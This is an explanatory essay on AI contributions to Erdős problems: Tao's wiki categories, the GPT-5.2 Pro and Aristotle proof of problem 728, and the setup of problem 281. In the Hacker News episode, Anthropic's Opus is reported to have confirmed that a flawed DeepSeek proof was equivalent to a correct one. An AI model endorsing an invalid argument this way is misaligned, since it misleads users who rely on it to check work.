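# Terence Tao's assessment of GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Erdős problem 281

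## How AI results on Erdős problems are recorded

Erdős problem 281, which Paul Erdős and Ronald Graham posed in 1980, is a question about congruences, the remainders that whole numbers leave on division. In January 2026 Neel Somani gave the problem to OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 Pro, which produced a proof. The mathematician Terence Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of an AI solving an open problem, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. A reader then found an older way to reach the answer, and Tao moved the result to another category on the public list of AI contributions that he had started. Both Tao's assessment and the move depend on how mathematicians record these problems and what they mean by "open" in those records.

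### Bloom's website and the word "open"

Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in print and in letters. He promised money for solutions to some of them, from $10 or $25 for a minor one to thousands for a few that he thought hard or important. The questions stayed scattered until Thomas Bloom, a number theorist now at the University of Manchester, began a list for his own use in 2023 and put it online as erdosproblems.com, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). People now refer to the problems by Bloom's numbers. Where Erdős had been vague, Bloom also worked out the most sensible version of the question. In August 2025 he added a comment section, which soon drew hobbyists and students as well as professionals. Tao, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, was a regular there.

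*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google DeepMind, counted 1,179 problems on the site in late January 2026, of which 483 (41%) were marked as solved. *Erdős problems in the AI era* lists 1,221 problems, 576 of them resolved, in a snapshot from 17 October 2026.

A problem's status can change from "open" to "solved" without any new mathematics. Between the start of 2024 and August 2025, before AI played much of a part, 111 problems changed status, and Quanta Magazine notes that mathematicians had settled some of these years earlier. In a disclaimer under open problems, Bloom writes that the status reflects "the current belief of the owner of this website", that there may be literature he does not know of, and that readers should search for themselves before they put in serious effort. Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025)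 wrote in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies from OpenAI and its academic partners, that in practice "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician looked on the internet for a published solution and did not find one. By that definition, a problem can be labelled open even if nobody has tried to solve it.

Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University who co-wrote the chapter on Erdős problems in that collection, spent time as a graduate student on what is now problem 490. He recommended it to fellow students as a beautiful question. Later he came across a 1976 paper that had already solved it, under the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős".

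In October 2025 the ambiguity caused public embarrassment. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI had given GPT-5 Pro a screenshot of the page for problem 339 and asked for a solution in the literature. The model found one at the first attempt. They then ran the same kind of search on every problem labelled "open" and found published solutions to ten of them. Sellke's announcement accurately described the ten as "listed as open". Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, instead announced solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* reported. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found papers that he personally had not known about. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Weil's post later disappeared and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised.

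The searches were good work, and they showed how hard an existing solution can be to find. Christian Pommerenke answered problem 1043 in 1961, in a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it was in an earlier paper in German. The paper that settles problem 515 mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. It proves a more general result in different terms, so a search for the problem's wording would probably have missed it. After October, Bloom, Tao and others also began to note on a problem's page when GPT-5 or another model had searched for an earlier solution and found none. Bubeck and colleagues call such a report a "soft certificate" that the problem is still open. It is better evidence than one person's afternoon of searching online, but it falls well short of proof.

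### The tools and the checking of a proof

OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025 in three versions, Instant, Thinking and Pro (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 with cutting-edge math capabilities*, 2025). Pro takes more time to reason before it answers. In *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (2025), OpenAI presented Pro and Thinking as its strongest models for mathematics and described how researchers gave Pro an open question in statistics, with no outline of a proof, and then checked its answer. OpenAI added that such models can make mistakes or rely on unstated assumptions, and that expert verification remains essential. These models write proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, where one false step is enough to invalidate an argument and tends to read as fluently as a correct one.

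One answer to that difficulty is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. The user writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, which accepts the proof only if each step follows from earlier steps or from theorems already proved in Lean, most of them in a shared library called Mathlib. Rewriting an ordinary proof in this form is called formalisation, and it used to be slow. Bloom and Bhavik Mehta took from January to July 2022 to formalise Bloom's solution of problem 47.

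Aristotle, a system from the startup Harmonic, has cut this to hours in many cases. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes three components. The first is a search program that tries to fill gaps in a Lean file, proposing one step at a time and following the most promising branches. The second is a language model that drafts a proof in prose, breaks it into short lemmas and translates each lemma's statement into Lean for the search program to prove. If the search program can't prove some of the lemmas, the model revises the list and the cycle repeats. The third is a separate solver for plane geometry. Harmonic counts a problem as solved only when the system has a complete machine-checked proof, and by that standard Aristotle solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the annual contest for school students. Users can also give it a finished prose proof,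 from a person or another model, and ask for a Lean version.

On Bloom's site, people use these tools alongside human review. Someone posts an argument in the problem's thread, and interested users look for errors. In November 2025, for example, Tao objected to a step in an argument about problem 1102 by Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and nearly completed a master's degree in mathematics, but after a quick exchange Tao agreed that the argument worked. When a proof comes from a language model, the poster or another user often runs it through Aristotle, as Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, did with a solution of problem 728 in early January 2026. Other users look for earlier papers, and Bloom decides when to change the problem's label.

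Lean confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the file. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the question Erdős meant to ask, and whether somebody answered it long ago.

### The wiki's categories

The October affair drew a lot of attention to the site, and more AI results followed. To track them, Tao started a public wiki page that lists AI contributions to Erdős problems by category. This section describes the page as it stood around 8 January 2026, shortly before the proof of problem 281.

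Section 1 of the wiki lists AI-generated results on problems with no known earlier solution. Section 2 lists AI-generated solutions to problems that people thought were open until someone found an earlier human solution. Other sections cover lesser or shared roles for AI, such as joint work with people, literature searches and formalisation. The choice between Sections 1 and 2 depends on whether an earlier solution is known, not on the quality of the proof or how much the AI did. Problem 281 moved from Section 1 to Section 2 after a reader found an earlier solution in an old paper.

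Problem 333, which concerns sums of sets of integers, is a typical Section 2 result. Barreto and a friend, Liam Price, had been giving GPT-5.2 batches of open problems. Early on 25 December 2025, Barreto posted a proof for 333 and said that, to the best of their knowledge, no language model had fully autonomously resolved an Erdős problem before, at least not one that humans had left unsolved. A solution is autonomous if its mathematical ideas come from the AI and people only pose the problem and check the answer. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős himself had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto conceded at once and asked everybody on the site to search the literature more thoroughly, "as someone who has fallen for this twice now". The first time was presumably problem 481, which he had solved some weeks earlier before learning that David Klarner had solved it in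 1982.

An AI solution listed in Section 2 was not necessarily copied. Feng and colleagues checked their own system's reasoning logs for three problems where it had reached a known result, and found no sign that it had taken the solution directly from the earlier paper. They could not rule out that the model had absorbed the idea in training, a risk they call "subconscious plagiarism". Nobody outside OpenAI can determine whether this happened with GPT-5.2 Pro either.

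At the start of 2026, one would have expected a new result to end up in Section 2, because in most previous cases, as Tao noted when writing about problem 728, a solution had later surfaced in the literature. In another post that January, Tao wrote that the more of the work an AI had done, the easier or less novel the solution tended to be. The fully autonomous solutions were short and largely followed a standard technique. Humans did most of the work in the difficult papers, using AI for tasks such as code, numerical checks and references.

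### What the wiki warns against

The wiki also includes cautions against reading it as a scoreboard. Other people's work from that winter illustrates most of them.

Erdős problems vary in difficulty by orders of magnitude. Some are central conjectures that specialists have worked on for decades. Hardly anybody has studied many of the others, and one of these may have stayed open for forty years only because no suitable person spent an afternoon on it. For example, Google DeepMind's system found a simple counterexample to Problem 397 in December 2025, and GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle later found the same one. The problem then turned out to be a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese Olympiad team. Feng and colleagues concluded that resolving an open Erdős problem can be "almost a triviality", depending on the problem.

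Few people have looked at the long tail, so few have reviewed its literature. The same team found that searching for earlier solutions and checking whether each answer addressed the intended problem took longer than any other stage of their project. Their tally of new autonomous solutions fell from nine to five along the way. The answer to problem 1089, for example, was an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seem not to have noticed that they were answering Erdős. The team suggested that humans had probably also found the remaining AI solutions years ago and never thought them worth publishing. That guess would be hard to test, but it could explain why AI results on these problems keep turning out to be old when human results seldom do.

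The wiki's list is also skewed toward successes, because people announce them and mostly don't report failures. It shows how many problems AI has solved but not how many it has attempted, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Some AI answers solve a version of the problem that Erdős cannot have intended. Feng and colleagues judged 63 answers technically correct, but 50 of these were mathematically meaningless for this reason. Sometimes the website had left out a condition, and sometimes the AI had chosen the wrong one of a technical term's two accepted meanings. For problem 75, the website had faithfully copied a mistake in Erdős's own paper.

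Problem 124 is the best-known case. In late November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev left Aristotle running overnight on several open problems and woke to an email with a complete Lean proof of 124. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, Nguyễn (2025) asked other Lean users whether this was a big deal. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and prominent advocate of Lean, answered that somebody first had to confirm that the statement was right. His caution was justified, because Aristotle had proved an easier version of the problem. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* explains that Erdős and three co-authors had published a harder version in 1996, which still appeared to be open. Erdős later restated it with altered hypotheses and may not have seen that the new version had a simple solution.

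A correct AI-generated proof may also lack the context a human author would normally give, such as where a method comes from and which earlier results it extends. Bubeck and colleagues include a warning from two researchers who asked GPT-5 about a certain kind of error-correcting code. After several bad arguments, it gave them an elegant proof that they took to be new, but Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. When the researchers asked GPT-5 Pro the question in a new session, it named Alon's paper.

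An error in the Lean statement can make a problem trivial even if the English wording is sound. In the Lean version of problem 480, someone had required *m* to be nonzero instead of *n*, and Aristotle promptly found a counterexample that depended on the typo. Alexeev had also seen reversed inequalities and forgotten zero cases, and found such errors more common than he had expected. Lean will accept a valid proof of a mistyped statement, so someone still has to read the first few lines to check that they state the intended problem.

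## Problem 728 and the phrase "more or less autonomously"

The fault in problem 728 was in Erdős's own wording, not the Lean version. He stated the question so loosely that it had trivial answers, and users of Bloom's site were still working out what he meant when the first AI proof arrived. Tao's phrase "more or less autonomously" comes from this episode in early January 2026 and refers to problem 728, not problem 281.

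### What Erdős asked

Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, traces the question to a 1975 paper by Erdős, Ronald Graham, Imre Ruzsa and Ernst Straus. For positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *n*, with *a* + *b* larger than *n*, the gap is *k* = *a* + *b* − *n*. The question is how large the gap can be if *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!·*k*!, where *n*! (*n* factorial) is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*.

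If *a* = 7, *b* = 5 and *n* = 10, the gap is 2. Then 7!·5! is 604,800 and 10!·2! is 7,257,600, which is exactly 12 times as much, so the first number divides the second. If *a* is 8 instead, the gap is 3 and 8!·5! does not divide 10!·3!, because the ratio is 4.5.

A useful comparison for the gap is log *n*, the natural logarithm of *n*. In 1968 Erdős posed a related problem in the journal *Elemente der Mathematik*, in which *a*!·*b*! must divide *n*! rather than *n*!·*k*!. In that problem the gap can never exceed a fixed multiple of log *n*, which can be shown by counting factors of 2. The exponent of 2 in *x*! equals *x* minus the number of 1s in the binary form of *x*. If *a*!·*b*! divides *n*!, then *a* + *b* can exceed *n* by at most the number of 1s in *a* and *b* together, and numbers up to *n* have only about log *n* / log 2 binary digits. Including *k*! adds about *k* more factors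 of 2. The gap then cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the condition that *n* and *k* together have no more 1s than *a* and *b* together. The old limit therefore no longer applies, and one can sensibly ask whether the gap can exceed any given multiple of log *n*.

The original wording put no upper limit on the gap. If *a* = *n*, then *k* = *b* and both sides equal *n*!·*b*!. For example, *a* = *n* = 10 and *b* = 5 give a gap of 5 and a quotient of 1. Increasing *b* makes the gap as large as desired, but these solutions are trivial.

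There are two natural repairs. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728*, a page in the company's public collection of conjectures written in Lean, requires the gap to lie between two multiples of log *n*, and *a* and *b* to be at least a small fixed fraction of *n*. Together these conditions rule out the trivial family once *n* is large, because its gap equals *b*, which is then far above the allowed range. The other repair is to keep *a* and *b* below *n* by a fixed proportion, so that *a* = *n* is impossible. The theorem that GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle eventually proved satisfies both. For any two different positive constants, there are infinitely many triples *a*, *b*, *n* for which the division works and the gap lies between those two multiples of log *n*.

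### Two prompts and a Lean proof

On 4 January 2026, Kevin Barreto announced on the problem's thread that he had a Lean proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written the argument in prose, and Aristotle had converted it to Lean. According to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, the prose contained some minor errors, which Aristotle fixed automatically. The proof settled one reading of the question, but the problem's page was too vague for anyone to be sure it was the right one. After some discussion, the participants agreed on what the problem should be, and Barreto's proof was a partial result for that version.

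The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could be extended to the version that the forum had now identified as the real problem. The response was yes. Barreto then repeated the same process with the two programs, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof of the full statement.

There was brief confusion over credit because some people thought the second proof relied on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result was not autonomous. Barreto explained that he had given the model no such observation. Tao vouched for this, which Sothanaphan says helped cement the consensus.

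A user called KoishiChan, who had often tracked down old papers behind supposedly new AI solutions, then looked for an earlier solution to this problem and found none. Meanwhile, Boris Alexeev ran Aristotle on its own proof to simplify it, and Sothanaphan used the simplified file to produce a version that people could read.

### Counting carries

The proof uses only triples with *n* = 2*m*, *b* = *m* and *a* = *m* + *k*. For these, the condition on factorials becomes a condition on binomial coefficients, the entries of Pascal's triangle. The task is to find *m* and *k* such that C(*m*+*k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*), where C(*N*, *r*) is *N*! divided by *r*!·(*N* − *r*)!. In the small case above, *m* = 5 and *k* = 2, and C(7, 2) = 21 divides C(10, 5) = 252, again 12 times.

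One number divides another when no prime has a higher exponent in the first than in the second, so the proof can take the primes one at a time. By a theorem Ernst Kummer proved in 1852, the exponent of a prime *p* in C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of carries when *m* is added to itself in base *p*. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, and adding 101 to itself produces carries in the first and third places. The exponent of 2 in C(10, 5) = 252 is therefore 2, so 252 is divisible by 4 but not by 8.

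For the other binomial coefficient, an upper bound on the exponent of *p* is enough. C(*m*+*k*, *k*) is the product of the *k* numbers *m*+1, *m*+2, …, *m*+*k*, divided by *k*!. One of these numbers has at least as many factors of *p* as any other. Among the rest, multiples of *p*, of *p*², and of each higher power that matters are no more common than among the numbers from 1 to *k*, so dividing by *k*! cancels all their factors of *p*. The exponent of *p* in C(*m*+*k*, *k*) is therefore at most the exponent of *p* in that one number. So it is enough to find a single *m* such that, for every prime *p*, doubling *m* in base *p* produces at least as many carries as any of *m*+1, …, *m*+*k* has factors of *p*.

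In the failed case with *a* = 8, we have *m* = 5 and *k* = 3, so the run is 6, 7, 8. The last number is 2³, but adding 5 to itself in binary gives only two carries.

Primes larger than 2*k* never cause this trouble. Suppose that the *j*-th power of such a prime *p* divides *m* + *i*, for some *i* up to *k*. Then the last *j* digits of *m* + *i* in base *p* are zeros, so the last digit of *m* is *p* − *i* and the *j* − 1 digits before it are all *p* − 1. Each of these digits is more than half of *p*, so doubling *m* produces at least *j* carries.

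For the smaller primes the proof uses a counting argument. Here *M* is a large number, *k* is roughly *c* log *M* for a constant *c* inside the desired window, and *m* is chosen at random between *M* and 2*M*. In base *p*, *m* has about log *M* / log *p* digits, and nearly all of them behave like independent, uniformly random digits. Each of these has a probability between a third and a half of being at least *p*/2, which forces a carry. Since *p* is at most 2*k*, the expected number of carries is at least on the order of log *M* / log log *M*.

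Two things could spoil a particular *m*:

- It could have unusually few large digits. If μ is the expected number, a standard estimate called the Chernoff bound says that the chance of getting half of μ or fewer is at most exp(−μ/8).
- One of *m*+1, …, *m*+*k* could be divisible by an unusually high power of *p*, which Sothanaphan calls a spike. This is rare because divisibility by a high power leaves only one possible remainder for *m*.

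The proof sets the threshold for a spike at an exponent of order log log *M*, far below the expected number of carries. There are fewer than 2*k* small primes, and adding up the chances of each kind of failure over all of them gives a total below 1 for large *M*. Some *m* between *M* and 2*M* therefore avoids every failure. The gap for that *m* is about *c* log *n*, as required, and ever larger values of *M* give infinitely many examples.

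Tao observed on the thread that the sum of the chances stays small even when *k* is as large as exp(*c*√(log *n*)) for some small constant *c*, which eventually exceeds every constant multiple of log *n*. The answer to Erdős's question, as reconstructed, is therefore yes by a wide margin.

### Pomerance's earlier paper and later note

Much of this was already in print. The closest work is a 2015 article by Carl Pomerance, a number theorist at Dartmouth College. *Divisors of the Middle Binomial Coefficient* proved that for each fixed *k*, the number *n* + *k* divides C(2*n*, *n*) for almost all *n*, meaning that the share of such *n* among the numbers up to *N* tends to 100% as *N* grows. Pomerance also started from Kummer's theorem. He handled the large primes by looking at last digits, and showed that for each small prime *p*, few values of *n* have too few carries or make *n* + *k* divisible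 by too high a power of *p*. He called the results "not particularly deep".

Near the end of the proof, Pomerance remarked that it could easily be adapted to the whole product (*n*+1)(*n*+2)…(*n*+*k*), and that *k* could grow with *n* if it did not grow too quickly. Because that product is a multiple of C(*n*+*k*, *k*), adapting the proof this way would give the divisibility needed for problem 728, leaving only the growth rate of *k* to settle.

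For small constants, the rate was also known. The published solutions to Erdős's 1968 problem show that, for some small constant *c*, the product of the first *c* log *n* numbers after *n* divides C(2*n*, *n*) for almost all *n*. This immediately implies Problem 728 with small constants. The AI proof newly allows the constants to be arbitrarily large, which requires *k*! because the logarithmic limit applies without it.

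Forum participants then asked Pomerance, who replied on 11 January that modifying his argument should give a similar result, using a lemma identical to the one in the AI proof that cancels *k*!. His *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* (2026), dated 27 January, proves that for almost all *m*, C(*m*+*k*, *k*) divides C(2*m*, *m*) for every *k* up to exp(0.8√(log *m*)). This is considerably stronger than the Lean theorem, which guarantees only infinitely many examples. For the full product, without division by *k*!, the note proves divisibility for almost all *m* with *k* up to about 0.72 log *m*. Beyond that point, the result no longer holds for almost all *m*.

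I would not read the note as showing that problem 728 had been solved in 2015.

Nobody is known to have completed the argument for gaps of this size before January 2026, and an adaptation written afterwards is not an earlier solution in the wiki's sense. The adaptation does show that someone who knew the 2015 paper well and was considering the right question needed little further work to reach the answer.

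### What "more or less" covers

Tao posted his assessment on 7 January, before Pomerance had replied. Tao called it a milestone that AI had solved an Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". The same sentence has four more qualifications, most of which press accounts usually omit.

The first is that the solution came "after some feedback from an initial attempt". Barreto chose the problem, prompted GPT-5.2 Pro twice and used Aristotle to formalise the results. People on the forum decided that the first theorem was not enough and specified what a full solution had to prove. None of them supplied a step of the proof, so the result meets the usual test for autonomy if fixing the statement counts as posing the problem. That is a reasonable way to count it, but the forum's objection still gave Barreto, and through him the model, useful information. A system given only the 1975 wording would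 have had to discover for itself what a full solution required, so "more or less" seems about right.

Tao's second qualification is that the AI solved the problem in its intended spirit, as the website's community had reconstructed it. He pointed out that this reconstruction was only a few months old, which helps explain why there was no earlier solution. The half-century between the 1975 paper and the proof is therefore poor evidence that the problem was hard, since for nearly all of that time there was no well-posed question to attempt.

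The other two concern the literature. The result was new "to the best of our knowledge", and people had already located similar results with similar proofs. Pomerance's note later strengthened the second point without contradicting Tao.

Tao regarded the episode as evidence that these tools were genuinely more capable than a few months earlier. He also thought it largely consistent with other recent cases, in which AI had applied existing methods to Erdős problems. These judgements are compatible because producing a complete, correct proof and then strengthening it on request within two days takes real ability, even when specialists already know the method.

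Sothanaphan's abstract describes 728 as the first Erdős problem "regarded as fully resolved autonomously by an AI system". In Sothanaphan's account of the events, "fully" mainly distinguishes this result from the partial one of 4 January, although the description sounds stronger than Tao's phrase. The abstract also identifies the "system" as GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle together. Headlines that credit only GPT-5.2 Pro omit Aristotle, which repaired GPT-5.2 Pro's errors and produced the version everyone could trust.

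### The remark about speed

Tao wrote that the solution interested him less than the new ability of AI tools to rapidly write and rewrite expositions of a proof. Aristotle produced a Lean file, which does little to explain why a theorem is true. Several people on the forum used AI tools to put the proof into ordinary language, fill in missing steps and relate it to earlier research. Tao found an early version "still somewhat clunky and 'AI' in feel", as The Decoder reported, but clear enough to convey the main ideas. After more revisions, he judged the text to be roughly at an acceptable standard for a research paper.

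Sothanaphan says that ChatGPT wrote a large fraction of the text. He says he went through several drafts with it, rewrote significant parts himself, and checked everything as carefully as he would check his own work before sending it to a journal. A table matches the lemmas to parts of the Lean file. One lemma plays no role in the written argument, and Sothanaphan kept it only because the Lean proof uses it.

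The rewriting also led to new mathematics. On 10 and 11 January AI systems solved two related questions, problems 729 and 401, and people then noticed that modifications of the 728 argument would settle them too. Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three, and later improved the theorem's constants in another conversation with ChatGPT. The original proof counts only digits that are certain to carry, which in base 3 means only the digit 2. But a 1 also carries if it receives a carry from the place before it, since 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Counting these cases raises the average share of digits counted from a third to a half, and the constants then match Pomerance's.

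An author might ordinarily spend weeks on one readable manuscript and then be reluctant to reorganise it, since every large change can introduce errors. A machine-checked proof makes this less risky by providing a fixed argument to compare each new draft with. Each draft still needs a careful reader. Lean had checked the file but not Sothanaphan's English, and he warned that mistakes were still possible.

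In its headline about problem 728, The Decoder wrote that Tao "warns the win says more about speed than difficulty". This is the outlet's summary, and it combines two separate points. Tao was interested in how quickly an exposition could be written and revised, not how quickly GPT-5.2 Pro found a proof. The part about difficulty comes from the wiki's general cautions about Erdős problems. Someone who saw only the headline could easily conclude that Tao thought the AI had merely done an easy thing quickly, which is not what he wrote.

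### Autonomy and difficulty

A week later there were enough examples for Tao to look for a pattern. In his post of 14 January Tao called the link between more AI involvement and easier solutions an "empirical tradeoff", and he arranged the recent results along a spectrum with four types:

1. AI solves the problem completely autonomously, with a short and mostly standard argument. In many cases, though not all, somebody had already proved a very similar result in a similar way.
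2. AI modifies an existing solution, which may itself come from a person or an AI. It might turn a partial solution into a full one, for example, or optimise the parameters of a proof.
3. People and AI tools work together in a complicated back-and-forth. The AI provides crucial calculations or proves key steps, and the result is a moderately complicated and novel solution.
4. People write a difficult research paper by mostly traditional means and use AI only for secondary tasks.

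Problem 728 fits the first type well because its solution uses a standard technique and the literature contains closely related problems. It also partly fits the second type, since GPT-5.2 Pro reached the full result by improving its own partial one. Sothanaphan's improved constants are a clearer example of the second type. The boundaries between the types are loose, and Tao said the spectrum could be described only roughly.

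Part of the pattern is a selection effect, according to The Decoder's summary of the rest of Tao's argument. Autonomous runs are easy to scale because once someone has a working routine, trying it on another hundred problems takes little human effort. This suits the long tail of obscure problems, many of which have straightforward solutions. Close collaboration takes much more of a mathematician's time, so people tend to save it for problems that seem worth it. Even if AI systems were equally good at both kinds of problem, the problems solved autonomously would still be easier on average.

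The selection effect is only part of the explanation. Tao also thought that harder problems still required people to plan the overall strategy while the model handled specific calculations or pieces of the proof. He estimated that only 1–2% of the open Erdős problems were simple enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal human help. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same autonomous system on both easy and hard problems and report every failure.

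## What problem 281 asks and how GPT-5.2 Pro proved it

On 17 January 2026, three days after Tao described that spectrum, Neel Somani gave problem 281 to GPT-5.2 Pro. The forum had needed to reconstruct the question for problem 728, but Bloom's page already stated problem 281 precisely, so Somani could paste the text into ChatGPT unchanged.

### One congruence class per modulus

The problem starts with an infinite list of moduli, *n*₁ < *n*₂ < *n*₃ < …, all larger than 1. For each modulus, someone chooses one congruence class, and every integer in that class counts as covered. For the modulus 3, the class can be 3, 6, 9, … or 1, 4, 7, … or 2, 5, 8, ….

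How much a choice of classes covers depends on how much the classes overlap. With the moduli 2 and 4, choosing the even numbers and the multiples of 4 leaves half the integers uncovered, because the second class lies inside the first. Choosing the even numbers and the class 1, 5, 9, … leaves only a quarter uncovered.

Erdős and Graham considered lists of moduli for which no choice does badly in the long run, so that the uncovered set has density 0 whatever the classes are. They asked whether finitely many of the moduli must then come close to this on their own. Let *a* = (*a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, …) be a choice, where *a*ᵢ is the remainder chosen for the modulus *n*ᵢ, and read *m* ≢ *a*ᵢ (mod *n*ᵢ) as "*m* is not in the chosen class for *n*ᵢ". The problem then has an assumption and a question:

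- Assumption: for every choice *a*, the integers *m* with *m* ≢ *a*ᵢ (mod *n*ᵢ) for all *i* form a set of density 0.
- Question: given any ε > 0, is there a *k* such that, for every choice *a*, the integers *m* with *m* ≢ *a*ᵢ (mod *n*ᵢ) for *i* = 1, 2, …, *k* have density less than ε?

The question requires *k* to be fixed after ε (say, one in a thousand) but before the classes are chosen, so the same *k* must work for every choice of classes.

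The reverse implication is easy. If the first *k* moduli always leave less than ε uncovered, so does the whole list, and since ε can be arbitrarily small, the final density is 0. This was on Bloom's page before the AI proof, along with two partial results. The first is that the assumption forces the sum 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂ + 1/*n*₃ + … to be infinite, because if the sum is finite, choosing the multiples of every modulus leaves a positive share of the integers uncovered. The second is that an infinite sum is enough when no two moduli share a factor.

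In general, an infinite sum is not enough. If the moduli are all the even numbers, the sum of their reciprocals is infinite, but choosing the multiples of each modulus leaves every odd number uncovered.

### When the moduli are the primes

The primes 2, 3, 5, 7, … are the simplest list that satisfies the problem's condition. By the Chinese remainder theorem, remainders for different primes are independent. For example, among any six consecutive integers, each combination of a remainder mod 2 and a remainder mod 3 occurs exactly once. So for any choice of one class mod 2 and one class mod 3, two of the six integers avoid both, a share of 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3.

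The same happens with more primes. For every possible choice, 2, 3, 5 and 7 leave 1/2 × 2/3 × 4/5 × 6/7 of the integers uncovered, about 23%. The choice doesn't change the uncovered share for any finite number of primes, so the only question is how quickly the product shrinks as more primes are added.

A theorem of Franz Mertens from 1874 gives the answer. As Androma states it in course notes on sieves, the product of the factors 1 − 1/*p* over the primes below *x* is close to *e*^(−γ)/ln *x*, or about 0.561/ln *x*, where γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. By this formula, reaching ε = 0.1 takes the primes up to roughly 275. The exact product drops below 0.1 slightly earlier, at 257, which is the 55th prime, so *k* = 55 is enough.

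Because of the logarithm, smaller values of ε require much larger primes. Getting below 0.05 takes primes up to about 75,000, and getting below 0.01 takes primes up to about 2 × 10²⁴. The same limits apply if every whole number from 2 upwards is a modulus, because the primes are among them and the composite moduli can only cover more. Kimi's *Residue Class Density Problem*, a transcript of Moonshot AI's chatbot working on the same question, also tries this list. It puts the *k* for ε = 0.01 above *e*¹⁰⁰ because it omits the constant 0.561. Including the constant lowers the figure to about *e*⁵⁶.

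When the moduli are the primes, a formula gives the answer. In a general list, the moduli have common factors in complicated ways, the proportion of integers left uncovered depends on which residue classes are chosen, and no such formula exists.

### The trap

If some choice leaves at least 10% of the integers uncovered after every finite number of steps, that does not by itself imply that it leaves at least 10% uncovered in the end, which would contradict the assumption. The reason is that density is not always preserved in the limit. For example, the integers greater than *k* have density 1 for every *k*, but no integer is greater than every *k*.

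Congruence classes can behave in the same way. Suppose we remove the class of 1 mod 4, then 2 mod 16, then 3 mod 64, and in general the class of *i* mod 4ⁱ at step *i*. Every positive integer is eventually removed, because *i* belongs to the *i*-th class. But the densities of the classes add up to 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, so at least 2/3 of the integers remain after any finite number of steps. After three steps, for example, 43/64 of them remain, or about 67%.

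This example doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the final uncovered set is empty and no finite *k* brings the density below 2/3. The theorem's assumption must hold for every choice of remainders, and it fails for the moduli 4, 16, 64, … when all the remainders are 0. The multiples of 4 then include the multiples of every later modulus, so the numbers that are not multiples of 4 stay uncovered, with density 3/4. Kimi rules out the powers of 2 in the same way, since with all remainders 0 they never cover the odd numbers.

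So a correct proof has to use the assumption for choices other than the one it begins with. A proof posted on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, did not. A commenter there had given the prompt to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and said that it had solved the problem too, much faster. The first step of the model's proof was correct. If no *k* works for some ε, then a single choice must leave at least ε at every finite stage. The contradiction then came from an assertion that the integers left at the end have density equal to the limit of the densities at the finite stages.

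The commenter had also shown both proofs to Anthropic's model Opus, which confirmed that they were equivalent. Another reader soon objected with an example like the one above. For each *n*, the example discards the integers whose remainder on division by 6ⁿ is less than 2ⁿ. More than half of the integers remain after any finite number of these steps, but no positive integer remains after all of them. Another comment pointed out that the whole problem would be a fairly trivial exercise if the false step were true.

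DeepSeek's answer is short and needs no advanced mathematics, and one person in the discussion found it easier to follow than GPT-5.2 Pro's. Most of the extra material in the longer proof deals with this one step.

### A larger number system

GPT-5.2 Pro's proof replaces the integers with a larger system in which limits behave properly. Okonkwo's *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* lists Haar measure, the pointwise ergodic theorem and a compactness argument as the proof's main ingredients.

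The larger system consists of the profinite integers. A profinite integer is a list of remainders, one for every possible modulus, that never contradict each other. For example, if the remainder on division by 16 is 10, then the remainder on division by 4 must be 2. Every ordinary integer gives such a list, but many lists come from no ordinary integer. One has the remainders 2, 10, 42, 170, … for the moduli 4, 16, 64, 256, …, which in base 4 are 2, 22, 222, 2222, …. Its remainders for odd moduli can all be 0. This list can't come from a positive integer, because the remainders would stop changing once the modulus was larger than the integer. It can't come from a negative integer either, because the base-4 digits would eventually all be 3s. One adds and subtracts profinite integers remainder by remainder.

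The Haar measure of a set of profinite integers is the probability that a random profinite integer lies in it, where "random" means that for each modulus all remainders are equally likely. A congruence class with modulus *n* therefore has measure 1/*n*. Adding a fixed amount to every member of a set does not change its measure.

For finitely many classes, the density and measure of the uncovered set are equal. Whether an integer avoids the first *k* classes depends only on its remainder when divided by the least common multiple of the first *k* moduli, so the density and measure are both the share of those remainders that avoid all *k* classes. In the example above, both are 43/64 after three steps.

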